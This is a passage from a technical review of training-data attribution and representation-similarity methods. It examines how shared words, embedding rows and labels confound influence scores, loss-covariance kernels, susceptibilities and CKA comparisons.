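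These results are from 2023, and the trend may not continue in the same way beyond 52 billion parameters. The evidence for the trend also comes from reading the top passages, without measuring overlap. Grosse and colleagues excluded from the displayed examples any passage whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because such passages often looked irrelevant. They note that these passages could be errors of the algorithm or real influence. A shared rare word would produce the same pattern, so the displayed examples may understate how often shared rare words led to high influence.

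Their cross-language test comes closer to a control. They took the ten most influential English passages for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same passages again. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size. Translation removes most shared words (though the speaker labels stayed in English), so the larger models' scores must depend on something other than those words. The test shows that such influence exists, but it doesn't show how common it is, because it used only two queries and passages chosen for their influence in English.

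The scores also depend on word order, which is further evidence that they don't just count shared words. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored made-up training sentences against it. Rewordings kept their influence if the name came after the description. If the name came first, the influence fell sharply, even with all the same words. Deleting the description from the reversed sentence made no difference, which suggests the remaining influence came from the name alone.

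### Finding the text that states a fact

Researchers have also tested attribution methods on fact tracing, the task of finding the training texts that taught a model a fact. The standard comparison is BM25, the search formula that adds up the IDF weights of shared words. BM25 has no access to the model, so it cannot measure influence. If BM25 beats an influence method, then a method can score well on the benchmark through word overlap alone.

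Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned a language model on about 1.6 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from encyclopaedia abstracts. They selected facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, they ranked all the texts that state it together with BM25's top 100 texts, 100 with the same answer and 100 random ones. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the position of the first correct text.

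BM25 scored 77.6 out of 100, while activation similarity reached at most 64.3 and TracIn at most 62.4. TracIn was used because the inverse Hessian required too much computation. Activation similarity and TracIn both did best at the embedding layer, which is the layer closest to the words.

Akyürek and colleagues then built a dataset of invented facts with less overlap. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and the relations were paraphrased. TracIn now scored 100, activation similarity 99.6 and BM25 87.7. The reduced overlap could explain these results, but the invented facts were also certain to be new to the model. It may have already partly learned many of the real facts, which would have left only small gradients for TracIn to use. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

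Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, added a test of influence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and traced 5,415 facts with a method called TrackStar. TrackStar takes the gradients for all parameters except the token embedding layer, scales them by the optimiser's record of typical gradient sizes, and compresses them to 65,536 numbers. It then applies an approximate inverse Hessian and compares examples by cosine similarity.

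They used MRR to measure whether the top ten texts stated the fact. To measure whether those texts affected the model, they gave the finished model one extra training step on each text separately and averaged the change in the probability of the correct answer over the ten.

| Source of texts | MRR, encyclopaedia sentences | Probability change | MRR, the model's training data | Probability change |
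|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts known to state the fact | | +0.52% | | |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (a text-embedding model) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, and TrackStar was more than twice as good at finding texts that change the model. Even sentences known to state the fact had less effect on the model than the texts TrackStar retrieved. A model may have learned a fact from hundreds of other texts, so one more statement of it adds little. A text that doesn't state the fact can still make the answer more likely by strengthening an association.

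One of the queries was about where Alemayehu Shumye died, which was Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different man, Alemayehu Mariam, an American professor who campaigned on human rights in Ethiopia. Chang and colleagues suggest that when a model has learned little about a person, it may rely on associations between names and nationalities. This is the Thistlewood case in real data. The shared name is a plausible cause of the prediction, but the passage is not evidence of what the model has learned about Shumye.

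Overall, 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Word overlap was common among influential texts, but it was not enough to make a text influential, since the passages BM25 chose had less effect. The single-step test favours gradient methods, because a gradient product is designed to predict the effect of a small step. It also does not show what would have happened if the model had been trained without the text.

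TrackStar also corrects for wording that queries share. Each query follows a template for its type of fact, such as "is located in the following country", and early versions of the method often returned texts that merely resembled the template. Chang and colleagues therefore estimated the curvature partly from the queries, so that directions common among them received less weight. This works like the rare-word calculation, except that words count as common if they are common among the queries. The correction raised MRR on the encyclopaedia sentences from 0.295 to 0.365, but raised the probability change only from 0.87% to 0.90%.

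BM25 has kept its advantage at finding stated facts with newer models. *DATE-LM* (2025) repeated the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues with 6,708 training examples. BM25 had an MRR of 0.680 on the data for Pythia-1B and 0.797 on the data for Llama-3.2 1B, while EK-FAC had 0.197 and 0.083. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25 found every relevant document on the synthetic task Rule Routings with 25 facts, while no attribution method exceeded a recall of 0.3.

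Part of this advantage comes from how researchers build the benchmarks. Chang and colleagues decided whether an encyclopaedia sentence states a fact partly by checking that both names appear in it, which they acknowledge slightly favours word matching. In *FASTTRACK* (2024), BM25's precision and recall fell by a wide margin after paraphrasing. BM25 also retrieved a passage giving a company's audience as 95 million for a query that put it above 100 million. An influence method's score relative to BM25 therefore doesn't prove that the method succeeds or fails at its own task.

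### Tokens with large gradients

Besides overlap, large gradients can also let a few words dominate an influence score. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, found that influence functions kept returning texts containing tokens with very large gradients. When they deleted such texts and retrained, the parameters could change very little or not at all. In a simple image classifier, the error in the estimated parameter change grew in proportion to the length of an example's gradient.

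Their adjustment gives each token the same weight. With $\ell_j(z)$ for the loss at token $j$ of the training text and $z'$ for the test example, the score is

$$\nabla\ell(z')\cdot N\Big(\sum_j N\big(\nabla\ell_j(z)\big)\Big), \qquad N(v)=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The "adjusted influence function" scales each token's gradient to length 1, sums the scaled gradients, and then scales the total to length 1. Ordinary normalisation scales only the total, so one token can still supply most of a text's gradient. The adjusted function contains no Hessian, so it is really a form of gradient similarity and has no built-in preference for rare tokens.

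Liu and Yang tested it on invented people with unique names. Training biographies in one dataset stated details such as a date of birth, while in the other the model had to infer them, for example from a statement that someone was born on a certain festival. The figures are the percentages of correct answers about a person for which each method ranked that person's text first. RelatIF, the usual alternative, divides a text's influence by the estimated size of the parameter change the text causes.

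| Model and dataset | EK-FAC | RelatIF | Adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, details stated | 9.3 | 21.9 | 95.6 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, details stated | 45.3 | 49.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, details inferred | 15.7 | 17.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, details inferred | 13.7 | 25.9 | 42.1 |

The improvement is large, but it isn't evidence that the method is less sensitive to overlap. Each person's name is unique and appears in both the question and the right training text, so a search for the name would probably find nearly all the right texts. Reducing the weight of tokens with large gradients may help because the name then makes up more of the score.

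Liu and Yang also deleted texts one at a time and retrained. For correct answers in the first dataset, the most influential text was always the expected one. In the second, it was the expected one only 13% of the time, which they attribute to other training texts that teach the model the facts it needs for the inference. The scores of 42% and 50% on the second dataset therefore mostly measure success at finding the person's text, not the text with the greatest effect.

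### Tests that control for shared words

Two studies from late 2026 use grammar to get closer to a controlled test. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares language models trained on a full dataset with models trained on the same data without the material relevant to a particular rule or fact. It then scores each training text by the difference between its influence on a preferred sentence and its influence on a dispreferred one. If the two sentences differ by only a word or two, most of their overlap with any training text affects both equally and cancels out. The study concludes that attribution is closely connected to what the models acquired from the filtered material, although the difference was small for reflexive pronouns and for some restrictions on forming questions.

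*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses EK-FAC to choose sentences that may have helped a model learn a grammatical rule without directly illustrating it. To check the choices, it retrains models without 60,000 of these sentences and compares them with models retrained without random sentences or sentences chosen by BM25. The BM25 comparison is important for this confound because if removing BM25's sentences does as much damage as removing EK-FAC's, the influence scores have added little to word matching. Such tests take a lot of computation. Training the study's 275 models took about 5,700 hours on high-end graphics processors, whereas computing the influence scores took 190 hours on cheaper ones.

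### Is it enough to leave out the embeddings?

Leaving the embedding table out of the calculation removes the direct path for shared tokens but not the indirect one, because the layers above still receive the same or similar vectors for the same word. The inverse Hessian can make these matches stand out even more.

In the EK-FAC formula, $a^{\top}A^{-1}a'$ measures how well two activations match. Averaged over the training data, an activation's match with itself equals $M$, the number of inputs to the layer, because the average of $aa^{\top}$ is $A$ and the diagonal of $A^{-1}A$, the identity matrix, adds up to $M$. The average match between two randomly drawn positions is at most 1, so in a layer with 768 inputs, identical activations match on average at least 768 times as strongly as random pairs. Damping reduces this difference. Context does too, because attention has usually mixed in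 information from other words before the first feed-forward layer.

The experimental results are consistent with the algebra. Grosse and colleagues included only feed-forward layers in their calculations, yet all 20 of the smallest model's top passages for the shutdown query shared strings of tokens with the query. TrackStar also leaves out the embedding table and takes its compressed gradients only from attention and feed-forward matrices, but it still linked two men through the name Alemayehu.

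The effect of shared words also does not disappear quickly as activations pass through a model. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a prompt, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares its words but not its meaning. In both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the prompt's activations are sometimes closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's. Such activations are one of the two factors in the gradients of inner layers, so these gradients can have the same bias.

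The choice of inner layers somewhat affects which passages rank highest. Grosse and colleagues took the 10,000 most influential passages for a query and ranked them again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the feed-forward layers. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the top passages from the lower and upper thirds contained the answer, "consumer price index". The top passage from the middle third discussed several economic indicators without using that phrase. These are individual examples, and only passages with a high overall score were included.

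Omitting the embedding table is also a problem when estimating the effect of removing a training text, because training updated the table but the calculation treats it as fixed. In the bilingual experiments of Kallini and colleagues, shared rows had a large effect on what carried over between texts. An influence score without the table can therefore miss part of a training text's real effect while still including similarity that comes only from a shared word.

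## How do shared parameters affect covariances of losses?

Gradient methods predict how each loss would respond to a tiny change in the weights. Adam et al. and Kreer et al. instead change the weights many times and record the losses. Their scores don't use gradients of individual examples, so a researcher can't correct them by leaving a matrix out of a gradient product. Noise in a shared row changes the loss of every example that uses the row.

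### Sampling weights and recording losses

Both methods start at the trained weights $w^*$ and draw new weights from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

where $L$ is the average loss over $n$ training examples. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours weights with a low training loss, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favours weights near $w^*$. No program can draw from this distribution exactly, so both groups use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is ordinary training with added noise. Each step is

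$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\left[n\beta\, g_t + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the average gradient on a small random batch of training data, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise drawn independently for each parameter at each step. At each recorded step, the program computes the loss of every example of interest. The loss kernel is the matrix of covariances between the examples' losses across the recorded steps. Adam and colleagues' largest experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. They recorded the losses of 10,000 images at 7,500 sampled sets of weights, which took three hours on four high-end graphics processors.

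The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues is the same covariance with a minus sign. If training example $z$ counts slightly more, weights that give $z$ a low loss become more probable. If those weights also give $z'$ a low loss, the expected loss on $z'$ falls at a rate equal to the covariance. The covariance therefore correctly answers a version of the removal question that concerns the average loss over the whole distribution of weights. An optimiser produces a single network, and treating the distribution as representative of many training runs is a separate assumption.

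### Shared rows without gradients

Kreer and colleagues expand the covariance around the trained weights. If the weight changes follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the two leading terms are

$$K(z,z') \approx g^{\top}\Sigma\, g' + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\left(H_z\,\Sigma\, H_{z'}\,\Sigma\right)$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the two examples' gradients and $H_z$ and $H_{z'}$ are the Hessians of their individual losses. Products of a linear and a quadratic term average to zero because a Gaussian is symmetric.

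The first-order term is the damped influence function, so a shared row contributes to it as before. The second-order term depends only on how the losses curve, so a shared row can contribute to it even if both gradients are zero.

Sharing a parameter can make two losses correlated even when both gradients are zero. For example, a small recommender system might predict a rating by adding one number for the user and one for the film, with half the squared error as its loss. If it perfectly predicts one user's ratings of two films, both gradients are zero, so gradient similarity is zero. If we then add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $s$ to all three numbers, each prediction's error is the user's noise plus one film's noise, so the two errors have a correlation of ½. Squaring Gaussian variables with mean zero squares their correlation, so the losses have a correlation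 of ¼. This correlation comes entirely from the user's number, so the losses for two ratings with neither a user nor a film in common would have a correlation of zero.

More generally, for a network with one output, squared error and perfect predictions, the second-order term is $\frac12(\nabla f^{\top}\Sigma\,\nabla f')^2$, where $f$ and $f'$ are the two predictions. Because of the square, a shared row that contributes negatively to the similarity still adds to the covariance when nothing else connects the pair. The dog and the cat in the earlier network of living things are another example of losses that can covary when their gradients are zero. If all the weights are zero, every gradient vanishes, but plain Gaussian noise gives the two losses a correlation of 3/8, to leading order, if both inputs contain the extra "pet" unit, and zero if they don't.

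For classifiers, however, the gradient and the Hessian of the usual loss shrink together as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, so the second-order term doesn't dominate. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations to get a correlation cancels this shrinkage, so shared rows can still produce a high correlation between two examples that the network classifies very confidently.

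### Recovering labels from an untrained network

Adam and colleagues report in an appendix that they ran the sampler for ten steps on an untrained model and recovered the inputs' labels perfectly. They attribute this to noise in the output rows, which can dominate the kernel at some sampler settings.

The earlier algebra explains why an untrained model is enough. In so few steps, the added noise has probably moved the weights by similar amounts in every direction, so $\Sigma$ is close to a multiple of the identity. The first-order term is then plain gradient similarity. With many classes, the residual factor in the output-layer part of that similarity is almost 1 when two examples share a label and almost 0 otherwise.

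Suppose the noise changes the output row for "terrier" in a way that raises that label's score. If the final activations of different images point in similar directions, as they often do in untrained networks with ReLU units, the score rises for nearly every image. The loss falls for images labeled "terrier" and rises very slightly for all others. The next step may lower the score again. After ten steps, each label has its own sequence of rises and falls, which all its images share. Noise in an output bias has the same effect, whatever the activations are.

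With only ten values each, even two unrelated sequences of independent values typically have a correlation about a third away from zero. For same-label images to stand out perfectly among a large number of classes, their losses must have risen and fallen almost exactly together. Adam and colleagues report the result in one sentence, without the number of classes or the rule they used to read off the labels, so it is hard to say how difficult the task was.

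As in Zhao and colleagues' work on gradients, the procedure recovers the labels from the loss calculation, not from anything the untrained network recognised. If a researcher shuffled the labels first, the procedure would recover the shuffled labels.

### Deleting neighbours with the same label

Adam and colleagues display the kernel using UMAP, which finds each item's nearest neighbours and places neighbours close together on a map. For ImageNet, they delete every link between two images with the same label before UMAP draws the map, so that no two images are neighbours merely because they share a label. They also leave out same-label pairs when they measure how often an image's 30 nearest neighbours belong to a related category.

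The deletion changes the map and that measurement, but not the kernel. With 10,000 images and 1,000 classes, it removes about nine of each image's nearly 10,000 possible neighbours.

Adam and colleagues describe the kernel of the untrained Inception-v1 as "essentially structureless", apart from a few outliers, even though an untrained model's losses can reveal every label. Both can be true because the map of the untrained model shows only links between images with different labels. For those pairs, the residual factor is the same tiny negative number whether the labels are two breeds of dog or a dog and a teapot, so the output rows add almost no structure to the map.

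The untrained model's map is a useful control for the larger groupings. Animals had begun to separate from things by training step 710, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and many smaller groups were distinct by step 3,290. None of these groupings was visible at the start, so the similarity between different breeds of dog appears to be learned. Numbers for the untrained model would strengthen the comparison, because Adam and colleagues report the neighbour measurement for the trained model but judge the untrained one from its map.

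Output rows still contribute to the trained map. If the network gives both a husky and a malamute some probability of being a wolf, noise in the row for "wolf" moves both losses in the same direction. This similarity comes through a shared row, but it counts as learned because it depends on what the network predicts. Two photographs of terriers may also be similar because the network learned to recognise terriers, but the deletion removes that similarity along with the spurious kind.

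In another experiment, they gave 1,000 training images random wrong labels and trained the network until it had memorised them. These images formed their own cluster, although they had little in common in content or label. Their losses varied about twice as much as those of other images (2.14 against 1.11). One plausible reason is that almost any change to the weights disturbs a memorised answer, so the losses rise together. The cluster would then reflect training and would not show that the network detects any similarity between the images.

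Kreer and colleagues keep same-label pairs, which suits their question because training on a terrier does change the output row that classifies other terriers. On ImageNet, the training images with the highest influence on a test image were often similar-looking ones with the same label. They also retrained a small image classifier on random subsets of the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, and found that the method predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC. They don't include a baseline that uses only the labels, which would show how much of that accuracy requires more than labels.

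### Addition and division

Adam and colleagues validated the loss kernel on a two-layer transformer that learned addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The transformer reached perfect accuracy on the training data for both tasks. They computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task.

The tested prediction comes from a short proof. Suppose the weights can be divided into two sets, $w_A$ and $w_B$, such that the loss on every addition problem depends only on $w_A$ and the loss on every division problem depends only on $w_B$. The total training loss is then a function of $w_A$ plus a function of $w_B$. The penalty for moving away from $w^*$ splits in the same way, so $w_A$ and $w_B$ are independent under the sampling distribution. The loss on an addition problem is therefore independent of the loss on a division problem, and their covariance is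 zero.

The results matched this prediction. Covariances between an addition and a division were narrowly concentrated around zero, while those between two examples of the same task were much larger, with a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. The map showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster of divisions with a dividend of zero.

Adam and colleagues are cautious about the theory. They call it "somewhat unrealistic" to expect deep networks to keep separate mechanisms in separate weights, since a single unit often takes part in several functions. Mechanisms might separate cleanly only after a change of coordinates. They also say they don't understand this network well enough to know whether it meets the proof's conditions.

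The experiment has another difficulty, which the paper does not discuss. Each task has its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms. The 5 in an addition and the 5 in a division are therefore different tokens, with different embedding and output rows, and only problems from the same task can share a number's rows. Because task and token overlap vary together, the experiment cannot show which of them separates the clusters.

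Counting shows how often problems overlap. The table gives the chance that two randomly drawn problems share at least one operand row, in either position, and the chance that they have the same answer.

| Pair of problems | Shared operand row | Same answer row |
|---|---|---|
| Two additions | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Two divisions | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| One addition and one division | 0% | 0% |
| Two divisions of zero | 100% | 100% |

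A few pairs with unusually large covariances can give a distribution a heavy tail, so the four per cent of pairs that share an operand may contribute to the heavy tails within each task. Overlap could also shape the map. Among 5,000 additions, a typical problem shares an operand with about 200 others and an answer with about 50, while UMAP usually considers between 15 and 50 neighbours per item. If shared rows raised the covariance enough, problems with numbers in common could fill every neighbour list, even if a learned method of addition contributed nothing. Chains of shared numbers, such as 5 + 8, 8 + 20 and 20 + 61, would then join all the additions into one cluster without linking them to any division.

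The small cluster has the same problem. Divisions of zero all share an operand and an answer. No other large group of problems shares both, because in every other case the answer and one operand in a known position determine the other operand. Divisions of zero therefore have the most overlap of any group in the experiment, which could explain why they formed their own cluster. The network may well have learned that zero divided by anything is zero, which would also set these problems apart, but the cluster is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

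These objections are inferences from the design and don't show that the kernel failed. Both tasks use the same attention and feed-forward weights, so separate vocabularies alone don't guarantee zero covariance between their losses. But the covariance might be close to zero in an untrained network, because the two vocabularies start with unrelated random vectors. Even through these shared weights, an addition example and a division example have little in common beyond their positions.

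Adam and colleagues report no untrained control for this experiment, and they describe deleting same-label links only for ImageNet. Their existing data could answer part of the question. About 95% of the pairs within a task share neither an operand nor an answer. If those pairs also have larger covariances than pairs from different tasks, direct overlap cannot be the whole explanation. (A redesigned test, in which the tasks share a vocabulary, would go further.)

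### From colour to category

The localisation strength $\gamma$ affects which similarities appear in the kernel. Adam and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs by average colour and measured how much more often than chance an image's neighbours shared its colour and, separately, came from a related category. At low $\gamma$, neighbours tended to match in colour. At $\gamma = 100$, for example, blue images had markedly low correlations with orange ones. As $\gamma$ increased, the colour effect weakened and the category effect grew strongly. The kernels changed little between $\gamma = 900$ and $\gamma = 1{,}500$, and the main ImageNet experiment used 4,000.

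Colour matches between images need not result from training. All images use the same first-layer filters, and photographs with similar colours give those filters similar inputs, even if the filters are random. This is the image counterpart of the indirect path. Adam and colleagues don't report the colour measurement for an untrained network, so the source of the colour matches in the trained network remains unclear.

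A high $\gamma$ does not remove the confound. In the Gaussian approximation, $\Sigma$ is close to $I/\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is very large. The first-order term then shrinks as $1/\gamma$ and the second-order term as $1/\gamma^2$, leaving plain gradient similarity, which includes the effects of shared rows and labels. A high $\gamma$ made the ImageNet neighbours more sensible, but those measurements had already excluded same-label pairs.

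The choice of $\gamma$ also partly determines the result, so someone who expects categories can raise $\gamma$ until they appear. If kernels at nearby values of $\gamma$ agree, the result is stable over that range, but the similarity may still be affected by overlap.

### Fixed rows and excluded pairs in language models

Language models give a separate loss for each token they predict, so covariances can be computed between the losses of any two tokens in context. In their language experiments, Kreer and colleagues vary only the attention weights, except in a comparison of computational requirements and in one figure, where they also vary the feed-forward weights. Embedding and output rows keep their trained values throughout, so the corresponding entries of $\Sigma$ are zero, which removes the direct path from both terms of the expansion. They compare this restriction with a similar one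 in EK-FAC and do not present it as a correction for shared words.

The restriction leaves the indirect path open, as it does in EK-FAC. But the method also gave high correlations between tokens that share no row. In Pythia-2.8B, these pairs included "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". Shared embedding or output rows for these words cannot explain the matches, although these are selected examples and their contexts may overlap.

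Holding the rows fixed may leave out a real effect of removing training texts. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of a 14-million-parameter model 100 times, each time on a random half of the texts, and compared the losses with each method's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.110 for the Bayesian influence function, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.221 for EK-FAC, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. They attribute the Bayesian influence function's low score, the best they found in a wide search over the sampler's settings, to difficulties in sampling. The fixed rows may have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the main cause, because EK-FAC also left out the embedding table and scored higher.

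Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into classes such as opening brackets, closing brackets and word endings, then averaged the normalised influence between classes, leaving out pairs in which both tokens were the same. A class of brackets has few members, so two tokens from it are often the same symbol. Without the exclusion, a match between identical brackets could be mistaken for a relationship between classes.

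They took a similar precaution when they predicted a token's class from the 30 tokens with the most influence on it. They compared the result with how common each class is among other tokens, so that a frequent symbol could not inflate its own baseline. The predictions generally improved during training, and by the end they were better than chance for every class.

Same-token exclusion removes only part of the overlap, because the words before the tokens being compared can still match. For example, it would keep the pair of losses on "afternoon" in "a lazy afternoon" and "brother" in "his lazy brother", even though the model computes both using the row for "lazy".

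In another experiment, Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial sequences, no two of which have a token in common. The first half of each sequence consists of random tokens and the second half repeats it, so a model can predict the second half only by induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. They trained a 14-million-parameter model from scratch, saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, and calculated the average correlation between different sequences at each checkpoint.

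The correlation between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. The correlations between the random halves, and between random and repeated halves, showed no such change. The rise came just after the attention heads responsible for induction had started to form. The sequences have no tokens in common, so the rise can't be explained by a shared embedding row or by the output row of a shared target. A fixed effect of position or architecture would have been there from the first checkpoint. This is the strongest evidence so far that covariances of losses can detect a common learned mechanism.

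### Susceptibilities and token identity

A related method compares tokens by how their losses depend on different parts of the network. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, define the susceptibility of component $C$ to token $y$ in context $x$ as

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right]$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss when only that component's weights change. A component might be a single attention head. Each token in context then has a vector of susceptibilities, with one entry per component, and tokens with similar vectors count as similar. Gordon and colleagues computed these vectors for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, and found 510 clusters.

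The choice of components affects the confound. Gordon and colleagues describe the components as attention heads, which would exclude the embedding and output rows. But Pythia-14M has 24 attention heads, and its vectors have 32 entries. In all six models they study, the number of extra entries equals the number of layers plus two. One feed-forward block per layer, the embedding table and the output matrix would account for them exactly. If those are the extra components, the vectors include the direct path.

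Gordon and colleagues keep pairs with the same token, but give two kinds of evidence that token identity isn't enough to explain the clusters. First, the same token sometimes appears in different clusters depending on its role. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket after a function name is in a different cluster from one that introduces an option in a list. Second, different tokens sometimes form a single cluster. One cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains several single-letter variable names after a multiplication sign.

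The predicted token alone can't explain why the roles separate, but the words around it could. A multiplication sign usually follows numbers and variables, while a formatting mark has ordinary words nearby, so the contexts of one use also share different embedding rows than the contexts of the other.

The mixed clusters have the same weakness. The variable names all follow a multiplication sign, and the last token before a prediction has an especially large effect on it. Four of Gordon and colleagues' six examples could share a preceding token (the multiplication sign, the exponent sign, "the" or a line break). The other two are better evidence because verbs such as "will" and "must" follow many different subjects, and the prepositions "to", "on", "by" and "in" follow many different passive verbs.

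Token identity still has a strong effect. Of the twelve groups of clusters that Gordon and colleagues describe in detail, seven contain only one predicted token. The average entropy of a cluster's tokens, a measure of their variety, is 1.23, which is equivalent to between two and four equally common tokens, depending on the base of the logarithm. They also mention an earlier study that clustered language-model gradients and found that most clusters consisted of predictions of a single token.

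The baseline analysis used plain Gaussian noise, without favouring weights that keep the training loss low. The number of clusters fell from 510 to 288 and the average entropy from 1.23 to 0.94. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. Sampling around low-loss weights therefore made the clusters depend less on which token the model was predicting. But both analyses used the trained network, so the comparison doesn't show which clusters training created.

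Clusters based on shared tokens could also pass two further checks. In the first, about half of the clusters matched a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. But activations also depend on token identity. In the second, clusters from the 14-million-parameter model remained recognisable in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the larger models read the same texts with the same tokeniser.

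Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which average susceptibilities for several kinds of token were small at the start of training and grew quickly. This suggests much of the response is learned, but small values can still form clusters. Before clustering, Gordon and colleagues rescale every component to the same variance, which would enlarge even a faint pattern in an untrained model. Repeating both steps on randomly initialised weights would show how many of the 510 clusters appear without training.

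## How do shared inputs affect comparisons of internal representations?

A network computes activations without the correct label and without any change to its weights, which makes them simpler than gradients and losses. In an untrained network, labels therefore can't make two inputs look related. The direct path is also absent because nothing updates or perturbs a row, so only the indirect path remains. Two texts that contain "lazy" send the same vector into the first layer, and their activations can stay alike from there on.

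Researchers use activations to compare two inputs inside one network, or to compare two networks given the same inputs. When they compare two inputs, such as the kitchen and river sentences, a shared word raises the similarity score. When they compare two networks, similarities among the inputs can raise the score.

### How two random networks can agree

Unit 12 in one network has no reason to correspond to unit 12 in another, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) and CKA don't try to match up units. They compare how the two networks arrange the inputs:

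1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each.
2. Within each network, compare every pair of inputs. RSA usually takes the distance between their activations and CKA the inner product. Each network now has a matrix with one row and one column per input.
3. Compare the two matrices. RSA correlates the entries above the diagonal, and CKA uses the formula given earlier.

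Rotating all of a network's activations or multiplying them by a constant changes neither score, because the arrangement stays the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues that the distances in such an arrangement are meaningful, citing the success of image-generation methods that rely on them.

In an invented example, two untrained networks read the texts "lazy cook", "lazy river" and "tax return". Each network gives every word its own random vector of length 1 and represents a text by the sum of its two word vectors. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two texts is close to the number of words that appear in only one of them.

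| Pair | Words not shared | Squared distance, network 1 | Squared distance, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy cook, lazy river | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| lazy cook, tax return | 4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| lazy river, tax return | 4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.98. The networks drew their vectors independently and have learned nothing, but both place the "lazy" texts close together because those texts share a word. CKA, computed from inner products consistent with these distances, is 0.99. This figure is less informative because, with three inputs and long vectors, each text's similarity to itself dominates both inner-product matrices, so CKA would be close to 1 even if the texts shared no words.

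Later random layers mostly preserve the arrangement of their inputs. If a matrix $W$ has $m$ rows of independent random weights with mean zero and variance $1/m$, then $(Wx)\cdot(Wx')$ equals $x\cdot x'$ on average, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Functions such as ReLU distort the inner products, but in nearly the same way across wide random networks of the same design.

### Regressing out the inputs

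Cui and colleagues found this agreement in real image classifiers. They compared a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet with a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They also made two effectively random networks by adding independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to every weight of the pretrained network. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the CKA between the first layers of the two random networks was 0.99. It was 0.95 between those of the pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy, which one would expect to have similar early layers.

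Their remedy is to estimate how much of each network's similarity matrix $K$ the inputs' own similarity matrix $K^0$ can predict, and subtract that part:

$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle}$$

Subtraction can leave a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which a matrix of inner products cannot have, so the method removes them and rescales the remaining eigenvalues. CKA computed on the resulting matrices is called deconfounded CKA, or dCKA. It was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair, which reverses the order given by ordinary CKA.

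The same subtraction works on the distances between the three short texts, with the count of unshared words as $K^0$. The coefficients are 0.98 and 1.00, and the correlation between what remains in the two networks is 0.19, down from 0.98. (Three leftovers are too few for the 0.19 to mean anything. Real comparisons use hundreds or thousands of pairs.)

The random ResNets' score of 0.43 is still well above zero. Two untrained networks with the same architecture can distort the inputs' similarities in the same way, and a linear regression doesn't remove nonlinear distortion. Cui and colleagues assume that input similarity has a linear, additive effect and that the residual noise is independent of it. They checked the first assumption by adding higher powers of input similarity, which improved the fit slightly in the deepest layers and hardly at all elsewhere. Because many pairs share an image,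 they also tested whether the residuals for different pairs were correlated, and found no serious correlation. But that test compares each residual with the next one in a list, so it could miss correlations among similar images scattered through the list.

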